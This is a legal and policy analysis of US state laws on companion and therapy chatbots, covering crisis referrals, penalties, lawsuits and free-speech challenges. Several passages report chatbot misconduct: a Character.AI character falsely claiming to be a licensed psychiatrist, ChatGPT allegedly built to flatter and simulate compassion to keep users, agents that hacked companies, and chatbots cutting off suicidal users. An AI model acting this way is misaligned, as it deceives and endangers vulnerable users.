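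Even a crisis protocol that works perfectly could miss slower harms. Vecchione and colleagues argue that safety frameworks focus on acute moments, while reliance on a chatbot deepens over weeks of repeated use. Someone who gradually stops confiding in friends may never write a message that a suicide classifier should flag.

### What operators must publish and report

Most of the laws with available texts let outsiders see something of how the protocol works, but in different places and at different times.

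| State | Must the operator publish its protocol? | Yearly report |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Not under the crisis rule | None under the crisis rule |
| California | Yes, on its website | To the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, from July 1, 2027 |
| Hawaii | No | To the Department of Health, from January 1, 2028 |
| Oregon | Yes, on its website | On a public website by December 31 each year |
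| Washington | Yes, on its website and in the app | Last year's referral count, published with the protocol |

Colorado requires operators to report yearly to its attorney general on their crisis protocols, according to Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026). The reports begin on July 1, 2027, and the state must publish them, as Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263* (2026) explains. California's Office of Suicide Prevention must also post data from the reports it receives. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) warns that a business complying with California's law should not assume it also complies with Washington's or Oregon's.

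California, Hawaii, Oregon and Washington all require operators to disclose the number of crisis referrals they made in the preceding calendar year. California's first reports cover 2026, so operators there should have been counting since January 2026. Washington's duty starts on January 1, 2027, and on a literal reading operators must have a figure for 2026 on that day. Oregon's first report, due by the end of 2027, would also cover 2026, before its law took effect. An operator that has kept a count for California could break it down by state, but without a count the figures would be hard to reconstruct.

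The count will be a poor measure of safety. In the illustration above, if each flagged person received one referral, the service would report 11,410 a week at the middle threshold and 51,410 at the low one. At the low threshold it would appear more than four times as active but find only 60 more people at risk. A low count could mean either that few users were in distress or that the detector missed them.

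Readers also cannot calculate a referral rate from the reports, because California and Hawaii limit them to the listed information, which does not include the number of users or conversations. An operator that shows the same person five notices may count five referrals. The reports would be more useful if they added the number of users, the number of people referred, and the detector's error rates on a sample checked by clinicians, none of which would require the operator to identify anyone.

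### Whether referrals end conversations that were helping

The main objection to automatic referrals is that they can interrupt the only conversation a distressed person is willing to have. One participant in the study by Vecchione and colleagues felt "no shame or judgment" with a chatbot but could not help feeling judged by a real person. Someone like that may not call a hotline. If the chatbot responds to a confession with a standard notice and then refuses to continue, the user may feel rejected and hide similar thoughts next time, making them harder to detect.

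Moore and colleagues cite research finding that discussing thoughts of suicide or self-harm can benefit patients, and note that exploring the feelings behind those thoughts can help. They add that indulging fantasies of suicide may make matters worse, and that chatbots may struggle to tell what a particular person needs.

Supporters of referrals can reply that the laws require a referral but don't require the chatbot to end the conversation. Oregon's rule on additional intervention is written for users who are still in the conversation after the first referral. A chatbot can show the 988 link, respond to what the user wrote and ask whether they are in immediate danger. If the conversation continues, an unnecessary notice does the user little harm, while a missed one may leave someone in danger with no human help.

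They can also point to how often chatbots have not directed users to help. Healthier Colorado (2026), a campaign group, cites a national study in which more than 40% of young people who had sought mental health advice from AI were never directed to professional help or crisis resources. Many of them may have asked about exam stress and needed neither, so the figure does not measure failures in a crisis. Lines for Life, which runs a service where trained teenagers answer their peers' calls, texts and chats, championed Oregon's law. Its *Governor Highlights Oregon Law Requiring AI Companion Apps to Connect Teens* describes the absence of crisis safeguards on companion platforms as a public health problem.

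California's wording makes the objection harder to dismiss. Chatbot operators there must report on protocols "to prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation", which could encourage a company to end the conversation as soon as the subject comes up. Hawaii's version of the clause refers to a response "promoting" suicidal ideation, which leaves room for a supportive reply. California's statute elsewhere requires the chatbot to refer a user who expresses suicidal thoughts, so it can hardly forbid every response. A company worried about lawsuits may still have its chatbot give the hotline number and then stop responding, and the yearly count would include that as a successful referral.

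## Who enforces the laws and what a violation costs

State agencies enforce most of the new chatbot laws, though the type of agency differs between states. California, Oregon and Washington also let users sue. *U.S. states are all over the map* (Lopopolo, 2026) gives the maximum penalties for Illinois, Nevada, Utah and New York.

| Law | Who can enforce it | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois therapy ban | Department of Financial and Professional Regulation | $10,000 per violation |
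| Nevada therapy ban | State health division | $15,000 per violation |
| Utah mental health chatbot rules | Division of Consumer Protection | $2,500 per violation in fines, and court penalties of up to $5,000 |
| New York's 2025 companion law | Attorney general | $15,000 per day |
| California's SB 243 | Injured users | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| Oregon companion law, from January 1, 2027 | Injured users | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
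| Washington companion law, from January 1, 2027 | Attorney general and injured users | For users, actual damages, which a court may increase |

The Illinois department licenses therapists, so it has experience judging whether someone is practising therapy. Its strongest sanction against a therapist is revoking their licence, but a software company has no licence to revoke, so the department depends on fines. It can investigate a suspected violation and, after a hearing, fine the company an amount based on the degree of harm and the circumstances.

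The Illinois process depends largely on complaints, because the department does not see what chatbots tell people in private. A complaint process works better against a bad therapist than against an unlawful app whose users like it. Most people in KFF's poll who had used AI for mental health were satisfied with the answers, so therapists and rival companies may be more likely than users to complain.

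### What counts as one violation

The Illinois and Nevada maximum penalties apply "per violation", but neither act defines what counts as one violation. Suppose an operator offers an unlawful therapy chatbot in one of these states, and 100 people use it for a total of 1,000 sessions, with 20 chatbot replies in each session.

| If one violation is | Number of violations | Illinois maximum | Nevada maximum |
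|---|---|---|---|
| Offering the product | 1 | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| Each user | 100 | $1 million | $1.5 million |
| Each session | 1,000 | $10 million | $15 million |
| Each reply | 20,000 | $200 million | $300 million |

The wording of the bans suggests different ways to count violations. Illinois forbids a company to "provide, advertise or offer" therapy. Therapists provide and bill for therapy by the session, so it is natural to count each session as a violation under "provide", while "offer" could describe a single decision to release the app. Nevada forbids making a certain kind of system available, which sounds more like one violation for each product, or for each person who could use it. Nevada also separately bans false claims, and each claim could count as a violation.

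In 1973 the California Supreme Court had to count violations by a company accused of deceiving people in door-to-door encyclopaedia sales. It counted one violation for each person deceived, however many false statements the salesperson had made to them. That decision doesn't bind courts in Illinois or Nevada, but it gives an operator a reasonable argument against counting each chatbot reply as a separate violation. Colorado placed its chatbot law within its Consumer Protection Act, under which there is a separate violation for each consumer or transaction involved. This rules out counting the whole product as one violation but leaves open whether a session is a transaction.

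New York's daily penalty avoids most of this uncertainty. An operator that goes 30 days without a crisis protocol risks up to $450,000, however many users it has in the state. That is a severe penalty for a start-up but a minor one for a company the size of OpenAI.

A penalty at the top of the range is unlikely in any state. Illinois must consider harm when setting a penalty, and a court could reject one far out of proportion to the conduct. But a small company that cannot rule out a $10 million penalty may leave the state, as the maker of Ash did.

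### What users can recover

California and Oregon set minimum damages of $1,000 per violation because the harm from a missing notice is hard to measure in dollars. Users can also ask for a court order and their lawyers' fees. Few people would sue over one missing reminder, but a class action on behalf of 50,000 users could seek $50 million.

Users still have to show that the violation injured them. Someone who always knew that the chatbot was an AI may struggle to show that a missing reminder injured them. A user who told the chatbot about a suicide plan, received no referral and then attempted suicide would have a much stronger claim. The operator could still dispute whether a referral would have changed anything.

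A breach of Washington's companion chatbot law is also a breach of the state's Consumer Protection Act. Private plaintiffs under that act must show injury to their "business or property". A subscription fee could qualify, but emotional distress or a physical injury could not by itself. A court may triple the damages, up to $25,000. The chatbot law was a response to suicides, and bereaved families can still sue under ordinary injury law, as families have done against Character.AI and OpenAI.

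California's prosecutors can also use the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets them treat a breach of almost any other law as an unlawful business practice, with a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. Both users and the attorney general could therefore sue an operator there over the same breach.

### Cases under older laws

The most prominent state actions against chatbot companies so far have relied on laws that do not mention chatbots. Consumer protection laws let a state act against a company that misleads its customers, for example by describing an untested product as safe. Licensing laws let it act against anyone who practises a profession without a licence, even if no customer was misled or harmed.

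Texas used the first kind in August 2025, when its attorney general, Ken Paxton, began investigating Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio, a tool for making custom chatbot characters, for allegedly marketing themselves as mental health tools. According to Lopopolo, Paxton's office demanded internal records to check for fraudulent claims and misrepresentations about privacy. The inquiry grew out of an earlier one into how Character.AI handled children's data.

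#### Pennsylvania v. Character Technologies

On May 1, 2026, Pennsylvania used a licensing law to sue Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, through the State Board of Medicine (Troutman Pepper Locke, *Pennsylvania Targets AI Chatbot for the Unauthorized Practice of Medicine*, 2026). A state investigator had posed as a patient and talked to a character called Emilie. According to Axios' *Shapiro sues AI chatbot over medical advice* (2026), Emilie claimed to be a psychiatrist with a medical degree and seven years in practice, and had taken part in more than 45,000 user interactions. It also offered to assess whether medication might help.

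The state wants a court order to stop the conduct and does not have to prove that anyone was hurt. Manatt Health describes the case as a test of whether a licensing law can apply to an AI developer itself. No court had ruled on that by July, and the company's response was due by September 1.

The case is difficult because users create the characters on Character.AI, and they have made more than 18 million, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. The company can argue that Emilie was fiction written by a customer and that practising medicine requires a person. Pennsylvania can answer that the company's model produced every word of the conversation, including the licence number. If the state wins, other states could use the same argument without passing a new law, since every state licenses doctors. Extending the argument to therapy would depend on how each state defines the unlicensed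 practice of psychology or counselling.

#### The suits against OpenAI

Kentucky had already sued Character Technologies under the state's consumer protection law. *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) calls the suit the first state action against an AI chatbot. On June 1, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its complaint names the chief executive, Sam Altman, and treats ChatGPT as a defective product, The Next Web (2026) reported. On June 12, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI for information on behalf of 42 states, according to Harvey's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026).

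On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that users would trust it and stay longer, and that it misled the public about ChatGPT's safety. The states want civil penalties, damages and orders to change the product, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). The suits also cover matters unrelated to mental health, such as AI agents that hacked other companies.

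Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska have companion chatbot laws, but those take effect only in 2027, so all eight states relied on consumer protection laws. Consumer protection laws let the states challenge the design of the whole product, not just a missing notice or hotline number. But the states must also prove more, because a consumer protection claim usually requires evidence that the company's statements or practices were deceptive or unfair. Under a law such as New York's, the attorney general only has to show that the operator had no protocol.

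OpenAI points to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for teenagers. Its spokesperson told Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, that the company wanted policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that the allegations may all predate the version of ChatGPT for teenagers introduced in August 2026. That timing would not excuse earlier violations, but it could weaken the case for ordering further changes. The states doubt that the new version is safer, and the watchdog Common Sense Media found that some of its protections did not work as intended.

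States that coordinate their lawsuits can force a company to change its products without a final judgment. In August 2026, Meta settled with nearly every state, agreeing to pay $18 billion and add child safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. A similar settlement could require OpenAI to follow the same rules in many states, including those that never passed a chatbot law.

### How Colorado would interpret its chatbot law

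Most of the new statutes leave the courts to define their hardest terms. Colorado's attorney general is trying to define some of them in advance through the rules proposed in August 2026. The office issued a revised interim draft on October 6, ahead of that month's hearing, so the August wording may change.

New York and Washington don't define when an interaction ends, but the Colorado Department of Law's wording would treat one as continuing through temporary pauses and across several conversations or characters, so a lunch break would not restart the three-hour count. Operators could avoid counting by keeping a notice on screen throughout, in type at least as large as any other text in the interface.

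Under the draft, if a user says they are in ninth grade or repeatedly talks about high school, an operator's failure to act would also count as evidence that it wilfully disregarded the user's age. The operator would have a weak defense if it argued that no employee had read the messages.

When assessing false professional claims, the Colorado Department of Law would consider whether the operator has controls to stop characters with names such as "therapist" or "psychologist" from misleading a reasonable user. This makes the operator responsible for policing names that users choose, which is the problem in the Pennsylvania case. But the department's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026) says the rule tries to distinguish false claims from role-play and fiction, so a user could presumably still rehearse a difficult conversation with a plainly fictional psychiatrist.

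Colorado's yearly report would be more informative than those in other states, because operators would have to give the total number of conversations alongside the number of crisis referrals, and the share of referrals that followed real signs of suicide or self-harm risk. They could submit a report written for another state if they added whatever else Colorado requires. The August text appears to contain a mistake, since the first report is due by July 1, 2027, but must cover all of 2027.

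It is uncertain how strictly Colorado will enforce these requirements at first. In a cover letter to the interim draft, the department said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, objected that this promise does not bind later decisions and that the final rules would arrive only shortly before the law takes effect. Its *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) asked for at least 12 months after publication, or a written right to correct a fault before facing a penalty. The Chamber's concern about later decisions is reasonable because Attorney General Phil Weiser's term ends in January 2027, days after the law takes effect. Consumer groups wanted stronger rules, and the privacy organisation EPIC testified for them at the hearing.

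### When different companies build the model and run the app

Tracing a violation to a company is simpler for Character.AI and ChatGPT, because the company that trained the model also runs the product. Many start-ups instead pay to use another company's model, so either company can cause a violation.

Suppose a start-up in Nevada writes a system prompt telling another company's model to treat panic disorder. The start-up chose the purpose and offers the app, so it is the obvious defendant. The model's developer can argue that it supplied a general tool that nobody had "specifically programmed" for therapy. Now suppose the prompt forbids the chatbot from saying it is licensed, but it says so anyway. The start-up did not knowingly cause the false claim, at least until someone reported it, and the developer may never have heard of the app. Nevada might find it hard to penalise either company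 for the first false claim.

Colorado's August draft partly addresses this problem by defining an operator as making a chatbot publicly available when it "develops and offers" the service to the public, including through sale or licensing to a third party. A developer that licenses a finished chatbot for other companies to rebrand would probably be covered. A developer that sells access to a bare model has a better argument that it offers no chatbot service. A start-up that writes the system prompt and builds the app seems to be developing the service, even if it argues that it only offers it.

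Manatt Health counted about 20 state bills on liability for AI tools in 2026, none of which had passed by July. One would have made chatbot providers liable for injuries even if they had acted reasonably. Another would have stopped AI companies from avoiding responsibility by arguing that a clinician should have overridden the AI's output.

Colorado's separate law on automated decisions, such as those about jobs or loans, could be a guide for assigning liability for chatbots. *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026) reports that in discrimination cases the law divides liability between developer and deployer according to fault, and that the developer is liable only if the deployer used the system as intended. A similar rule for chatbots would protect a developer whose terms forbid therapy if a start-up used its model for therapy anyway, but would protect it less if the model gave dangerous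 replies in ordinary, permitted use.

Until legislatures choose a rule, companies can divide the cost by contract. Alston & Bird (2026) advises businesses that deploy chatbots to allocate risk clearly. A start-up might negotiate for the developer to reimburse any penalty it incurs because the model doesn't follow a correct instruction. The state could still pursue the start-up, and the contract's liability cap would limit the reimbursement.

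Colorado's draft report calls for a detailed account of how the operator prevents harmful replies, and lists model training and refusal behaviour among its examples. The department could demand supporting records within 30 days. A start-up that rents its model may have none of these records, so its contract also needs to require the developer to supply them and to warn the start-up before changing the model.

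## Whether the state laws will survive

Companies can challenge the state chatbot laws in court as restrictions on free speech or burdens on interstate commerce. They can also ask Congress to override (preempt) the state laws with a federal law. The free speech challenge is the most serious threat to the therapy bans, because the Supreme Court ruled in March 2026 that a counsellor's talk therapy is speech, even if a state calls it treatment.

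### The line between speech and professional conduct

Under the First Amendment, the government has much less power to regulate speech than conduct. A state can license surgeons because surgery is conduct, and it can require them to explain the risks because the explanation accompanies a physical procedure. Talk therapy is harder to classify as speech or conduct, and the classification often decides the case because it determines how much the state has to prove.

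| What the law restricts | What the state generally has to show |
|---|---|
| Conduct, affecting speech only incidentally | A rational link to a legitimate aim |
| Speech, whatever its content | That the law advances an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary (intermediate scrutiny) |
| Speech because of its content | That the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest (strict scrutiny) |
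| Speech because of the view it expresses | Courts almost never uphold such a law |

#### Chiles v. Salazar

In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the Supreme Court considered a Colorado law that prohibited licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity (conversion therapy) but let them support a minor's identity or gender transition. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who uses only talk therapy, challenged the law. The lower courts treated her work as professional conduct and required Colorado to show only that the law was rational.

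The Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that the law, as applied to Chiles, restricted speech because of its viewpoint. It sent the case back for the lower courts to apply a stricter test. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that speech doesn't become conduct just because a state calls it a "treatment" or a "therapeutic modality".

The ruling left licensing mostly undecided. Gorsuch wrote that licensing laws have traditionally set qualifications for a profession, which is different from dictating a professional's point of view. But he noted that the first state bill to license counsellors apparently dates only from 1976, so states may struggle to show a long tradition of regulating talk therapy. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote that a law restricting the content of therapy without favouring a viewpoint would raise a harder question. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented,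 arguing that states may set standards for medical care even when a professional delivers it in words.

#### The two Brokamp cases

Elizabeth Brokamp, a counsellor licensed in Virginia who sees clients only online, challenged New York's requirement that she get a licence there. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, rejected her challenge in *Brokamp v. James* (2023). The court held that the requirement was content-neutral because it applied whatever she and a client discussed. The requirement depended on whether the conversation had a therapeutic purpose, addressed a mental disorder or problem, and took place in a professional practice or other organised setting. The court found that it passed intermediate scrutiny, and cited the legislature's findings that the public needed protection from unqualified counsellors.

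Three years later, Brokamp won a similar case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Brokamp v. District of Columbia* (2026). Judge Timothy Kelly relied on *Chiles* to treat her counselling as speech. He assumed intermediate scrutiny applied and found that the District failed even that test. After years of litigation, the District had no evidence of poor care by unlicensed counsellors there. It could also have protected residents by recognising her Virginia licence. The order protects only Brokamp, and she did not challenge the District's separate rule against falsely using a licensed counsellor's title.

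The two courts disagreed mainly about how much evidence a government needs. The Second Circuit may soon return to that question in a case about Upsolve, a non-profit whose trained volunteers advise people facing debt lawsuits. In September 2025 the court extended its Brokamp reasoning to New York's ban on unlicensed legal advice, according to Law360's *2nd Circ. Allows NY AG To Curb Nonprofit's Debtor Coaching*. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Debt Group’s Free Speech Suit* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear Upsolve's appeal the day before it decided Chiles. The case is now back at the Second Circuit. Manhattan Institute's *Amicus Brief*, which supports Upsolve, says the important question is whether the state must present evidence that the advice harms anyone.

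### How each kind of chatbot law might fare

#### Therapy bans

A state can defend a therapy ban as a rule about who may provide therapy. Illinois's ban on offering AI therapy applies whatever treatment the chatbot recommends, so it does not favour a viewpoint. Vermont can also rely on the Second Circuit's Brokamp decision, which binds federal courts there unless Chiles has undermined it.

But a ban restricts more than a licensing rule. New York offered Brokamp a simplified way to qualify, while a chatbot cannot get an Illinois licence however well it performs. Under intermediate scrutiny, an operator could argue that Utah protects users with lighter rules on disclosure, advertising and data. Illinois could answer that Utah does not require proof that a chatbot is safe before people use it. Illinois could also argue that the case the District lost was different, because Brokamp had already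 shown her competence to Virginia, while no state has examined the chatbot.

States also have more evidence of harm than the District did, including the tests by Moore's team in which commercial therapy bots often replied badly to people in danger. But those tests used old models, and an operator with a good recent trial of its product could argue that the ban is unconstitutional as applied to that product. If it won, the ban would still apply to its competitors.

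The limits on licensed professionals raise a different problem because Illinois's definition of therapeutic communication includes offering reassurance or empathy, so a regulator has to look at what the AI said. A court might find that this part of the act restricts speech based on its content but not its viewpoint, which is the situation Kagan left open.

#### Title restrictions

Title restrictions are easier to defend because the First Amendment does not protect fraud, and states can ban misleading advertising. A company that advertises its software as a licensed psychologist has a weak First Amendment argument. A company whose chatbot plays a psychologist in an obviously fictional story has a stronger one, since the Supreme Court refused in 2012 to treat all false statements as unprotected. Colorado's draft rules try to separate deception from role-play, which could help its law survive.

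#### Notices and referrals

Courts are more lenient towards laws that require businesses to disclose factual, uncontroversial information in commercial speech. The Supreme Court repeated this exception in Chiles. A notice that a chatbot is not human fits this description well. An operator could object that a private conversation is not commercial speech, but the notice describes the product the operator is selling.

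A referral to the 988 lifeline fits less exactly because the lifeline is someone else's service. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled against a California law that made pregnancy clinics tell patients about state-funded services, including abortion. A state defending a referral requirement can answer that a suicide hotline is far less controversial than abortion.

#### Limits on what chatbots say to minors

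New York's ban on giving minors opinions or flattery may be more vulnerable than any of these rules, because a reply's legality depends on its content. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. New York could argue that courts should apply a more lenient test because its ban aims to prevent emotional dependence, not to suppress ideas. An operator could reply that a ban on all personal opinions covers ordinary discussion of books and politics.

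### Whether a chatbot's output is anyone's speech

These arguments assume that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's replies. Unlike Chiles and Brokamp, a model has no constitutional rights, so an operator would have to argue that the replies are the operator's own speech or that users have a right to receive them.

The operator can compare itself to a game studio, which has free speech rights in the lines its characters speak, because the operator chooses the system prompt and decides how the chatbot should behave. The state can reply that nobody at the company chose the words of a particular answer, or even knew about it. Claiming the chatbot's answers as its own speech could also hurt the company in other lawsuits. In Pennsylvania's suit, for example, the maker of Character.AI has reason to attribute the character that posed as a psychiatrist to the customer who created it.

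In May 2025, the federal judge in Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. But she let the company assert its users' right to receive speech. The case settled in January 2026, before an appeals court could consider whether the output was speech.

If higher courts decide that chatbot output isn't protected speech, states will need to show only a rational reason for most of their rules, and nearly all the laws should survive. If it is protected, the type of rule and the evidence behind it will matter much more.

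### Burdens on interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade between states. Courts have inferred that states may not unduly restrict that trade even when Congress has passed no law, a principle known as the dormant Commerce Clause. Laws that favour local businesses are most at risk under this principle. The chatbot laws do not appear to favour local businesses, since Illinois bans therapy chatbots from Chicago as well as San Francisco.

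Operators' main complaint is that one state's rules can force changes to a national product. Pork producers made a similar complaint in the Supreme Court case *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs, including those raised in other states. The producers argued that the law's substantial costs outside California outweighed its benefits to Californians.

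The Supreme Court upheld the animal welfare law. It refused to adopt a rule that would automatically invalidate state laws that treat all businesses alike but affect businesses in other states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023). SCOTUSblog's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* records a vote of five to four, but the justices unanimously rejected the argument about effects outside the state, according to *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause*.

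An operator can still ask a court to weigh a law's burden on interstate trade against its local benefits, a test called Pike balancing. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That California Pork Regulations Do Not Violate the Dormant* notes that a majority of the justices reaffirmed this test. The burden has to be clearly excessive relative to the benefits, which is hard to prove for a rule that applies only to users in one state. A farmer may not know which pigs will end up in California, but a chatbot operator can show a notice in Seattle without showing it in Miami. The operator has to pay for software that locates users and applies the right rules, but it can leave the product unchanged elsewhere.

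Limiting each law's duties to users in its own state also reduces conflicts between laws. Colorado requires operators to respond to repeated signs of a crisis, while New York restricts what a chatbot may remember about a minor. An operator can follow both if it applies each only in its own state. A teenager who travels between the two states is harder to handle, but this is a much smaller problem than two incompatible national rules.

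Washington's law would be more vulnerable to a legal challenge if the state read it literally, as covering users anywhere. If the state tried to enforce the law over a Florida user's conversation with a California company's chatbot, the company could argue that the state was directly regulating business with no connection to Washington.

### The executive order and xAI's suit

In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order meant to restrain state regulation of AI. The order directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge laws that were more than "minimally burdensome", according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026). Trump also directed the Commerce Department to list problematic laws, and threatened to restrict broadband and other grants to states with such laws.

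The White House said it would not target state laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud. Most companion chatbot laws fit that description. States could argue that therapy bans do too, because they protect patients from unqualified treatment, but the administration might consider a complete ban too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, or persuade Congress to override it.

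The administration has done little so far to carry out its threats. Manatt Health reports that the Commerce Department was due to evaluate state laws by March 11, 2026, but had not published the results by July. By then, the Justice Department's only action had been to join one company's lawsuit against a state.

On April 9, 2026, xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, challenged Colorado's 2024 law on discrimination by AI systems. That law is separate from the state's chatbot laws. xAI argued that it violated free speech and equal protection, burdened interstate commerce and was too vague. The Justice Department intervened on April 24, arguing that the law effectively made developers take account of characteristics such as race and sex. Three days later, a federal court halted enforcement while the case continued.

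Colorado's legislature passed a much narrower replacement on May 14, removing developers' duty to use reasonable care to prevent discrimination. This eliminated the suit's main target before the court had ruled on the merits. The lawsuit added to existing pressure for change, as Governor Jared Polis had asked for revisions when he signed the original law.

The Justice Department's equal protection argument hardly applies to chatbot laws, which do not require operators to consider race or sex. Vagueness is a more plausible objection to terms such as "flattery", or to Illinois's inclusion of services that "improve" mental health. Brokamp also argued that the licensing laws in New York and the District were too vague, and both courts rejected that argument.

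### Bills in Congress

The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft from June 2026, would probably leave most chatbot laws alone. It would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on their use or deployment, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Licensing laws, therapy bans, and requirements for notices and crisis protocols mostly concern how companies offer a finished product. The draft would instead displace laws such as a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, according to an explanatory document from Representative Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors.

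Some groups that opposed the draft said its effect would be wider than its wording suggested. The chatbot laws give some basis for this concern. Nevada's therapy ban depends on how a company programmed its system, and an operator might have to retrain the model to meet some rules on harmful replies. A company could argue that such rules regulate development. States could answer that the operator breaks them only when it makes the chatbot available.

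A Senate draft under negotiation in September 2026 could reach further. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would override state AI laws, require developers to guard against catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe models. The negotiators had not published the text. If the bill preempted only state laws on catastrophic risks, the chatbot laws would survive. A clause covering every state law about AI could displace both the companion laws and the therapy bans. It would be less likely to displace older licensing laws that do not mention AI, such as the medical practice statute Pennsylvania is using against Character.AI's maker.

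Two other bills deal directly with chatbots. By late August, the KIDS Act had passed the House and the CHATBOT Act had passed a Senate committee, according to the tracker kept by Gluck and Fryc. Both would require chatbots to disclose to all users that they are not human, and the KIDS Act would require a reminder every three hours. These duties overlap with the companion laws, so the effect on those laws would depend on the wording of any preemption clause. For example, Washington State could keep its hourly reminder for minors if Congress set a minimum standard, but not if Congress barred states from having their own rules on the same subject.

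| Proposal | Would it displace companion chatbot laws? | Would it displace therapy bans and licensing laws? |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Mostly no | Probably not |
| Senate draft of September 2026 | Unclear | Bans possibly, general licensing laws probably not |
| KIDS Act | Depends on the final preemption clause | Unlikely unless that clause is very broad |
| CHATBOT Act | Depends on the final preemption clause | Unlikely unless that clause is very broad |

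The next Congress takes office on January 3, 2027. Any bill that the current Congress has not passed by then will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Operators therefore have little reason to delay preparing for the state laws that take effect on January 1.

### The Food and Drug Administration's role

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. The maker's claims are important evidence of that intent. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression is therefore likely to be a device, while one sold for relaxation may count as a general wellness product, which the agency largely leaves alone. An operator that avoids medical claims to avoid FDA regulation may still fall under Illinois's broader ban.

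The FDA had not authorised any mental health device that used generative AI when its advisory committee discussed such devices in November 2025. If it does authorise one, the operator might argue that federal law overrides a state therapy ban, because the federal device statute prevents states from adding certain safety or effectiveness requirements to federal ones.

The strength of that argument depends on how the agency authorises the product. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that full premarket approval, the agency's most demanding review, can displace state claims that would impose different safety requirements. In 1996 it had allowed such claims over a device the agency had cleared as substantially equivalent to an older one. The maker of a therapy chatbot cleared this way would therefore have a weaker case against Illinois. The state could also argue that its ban regulates who may practise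 therapy, which federal device law generally leaves to the states.

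## What telehealth licensing shows about a patchwork

Unless Congress or the courts remove the state laws, operators will have to follow many of them at once. Telehealth clinicians, who treat patients by video, phone or message, have had a similar problem for decades because each state licenses its own professionals. States have settled whose law governs a remote session and have made it easier for clinicians to get permission to work across state lines, but they have done much less to make their rules alike.

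### The patient-location rule

In telehealth, care takes place where the patient is during the session, so the clinician needs that state's permission to provide it. A psychologist in Chicago who holds a video session with someone in Milwaukee is practising in Wisconsin, even if that person lives in Chicago and is calling from a hotel.

The rule follows from the states' power to license the health professions. In 2014 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the agencies that license doctors, included it in a model policy on telemedicine.

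States apply the law of the state where the patient is, which lets patients complain to their own state's board but leaves clinicians to find out where each patient is. Applying the law of the clinician's state would be simpler for clinicians, because they always know where they are. But a state could then do little about an unqualified person who treated its residents from across the border, and telehealth companies could set up wherever the rules were weakest.

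#### Hageseth v. Superior Court

The best-known case about prescribing across state lines began in June 2005, when John McKay, a 19-year-old Stanford student, ordered fluoxetine (generic Prozac) from a foreign website. Christian Hageseth, a psychiatrist in Colorado, received McKay's order and health questionnaire and issued a prescription without speaking to him. A pharmacy in Mississippi posted the drug to California. McKay died by suicide that August (American Medical News, 2007). California prosecutors charged Hageseth with practising medicine without a California licence, a felony, and the court set bail at $500,000.

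Hageseth was in Colorado throughout. According to the California Court of Appeal's decision in *Hageseth v. Superior Court* (2007), he never communicated directly with anyone in California about the prescription and dealt only with the company that passed him the order. The court still ruled that California could prosecute him. In *Is it a Crime to Prescribe Medication in Cyberspace?*, Ramasastry (2007) agreed with the ruling.

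Hageseth pleaded no contest in February 2009, according to Palo Alto Online's *Doctor convicted in Internet prescriptions case* (2009), and received nine months in jail. American Medical News' *Doctor gets jail time for online, out-of-state prescribing* (2009) reported that the case was believed to be the first of its kind to cross state lines.

A state's licensing law may therefore apply to an operator with no office or staff there. But McKay's order was for delivery to California, so Hageseth had reason to expect that California law might apply, whereas a chatbot operator ships nothing and may not know where a user is.

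### How clinicians handle location

Remote therapists generally ask where the client is at the start of each session and note the answer in the client's record. Many ask for a street address, which they would also need to send help in an emergency. If the therapist isn't allowed to practise in the client's state, they reschedule or refer the client to someone who is. If the client is in crisis, the therapist would normally stay on the line until help arrives, even if they aren't allowed to practise in that state.

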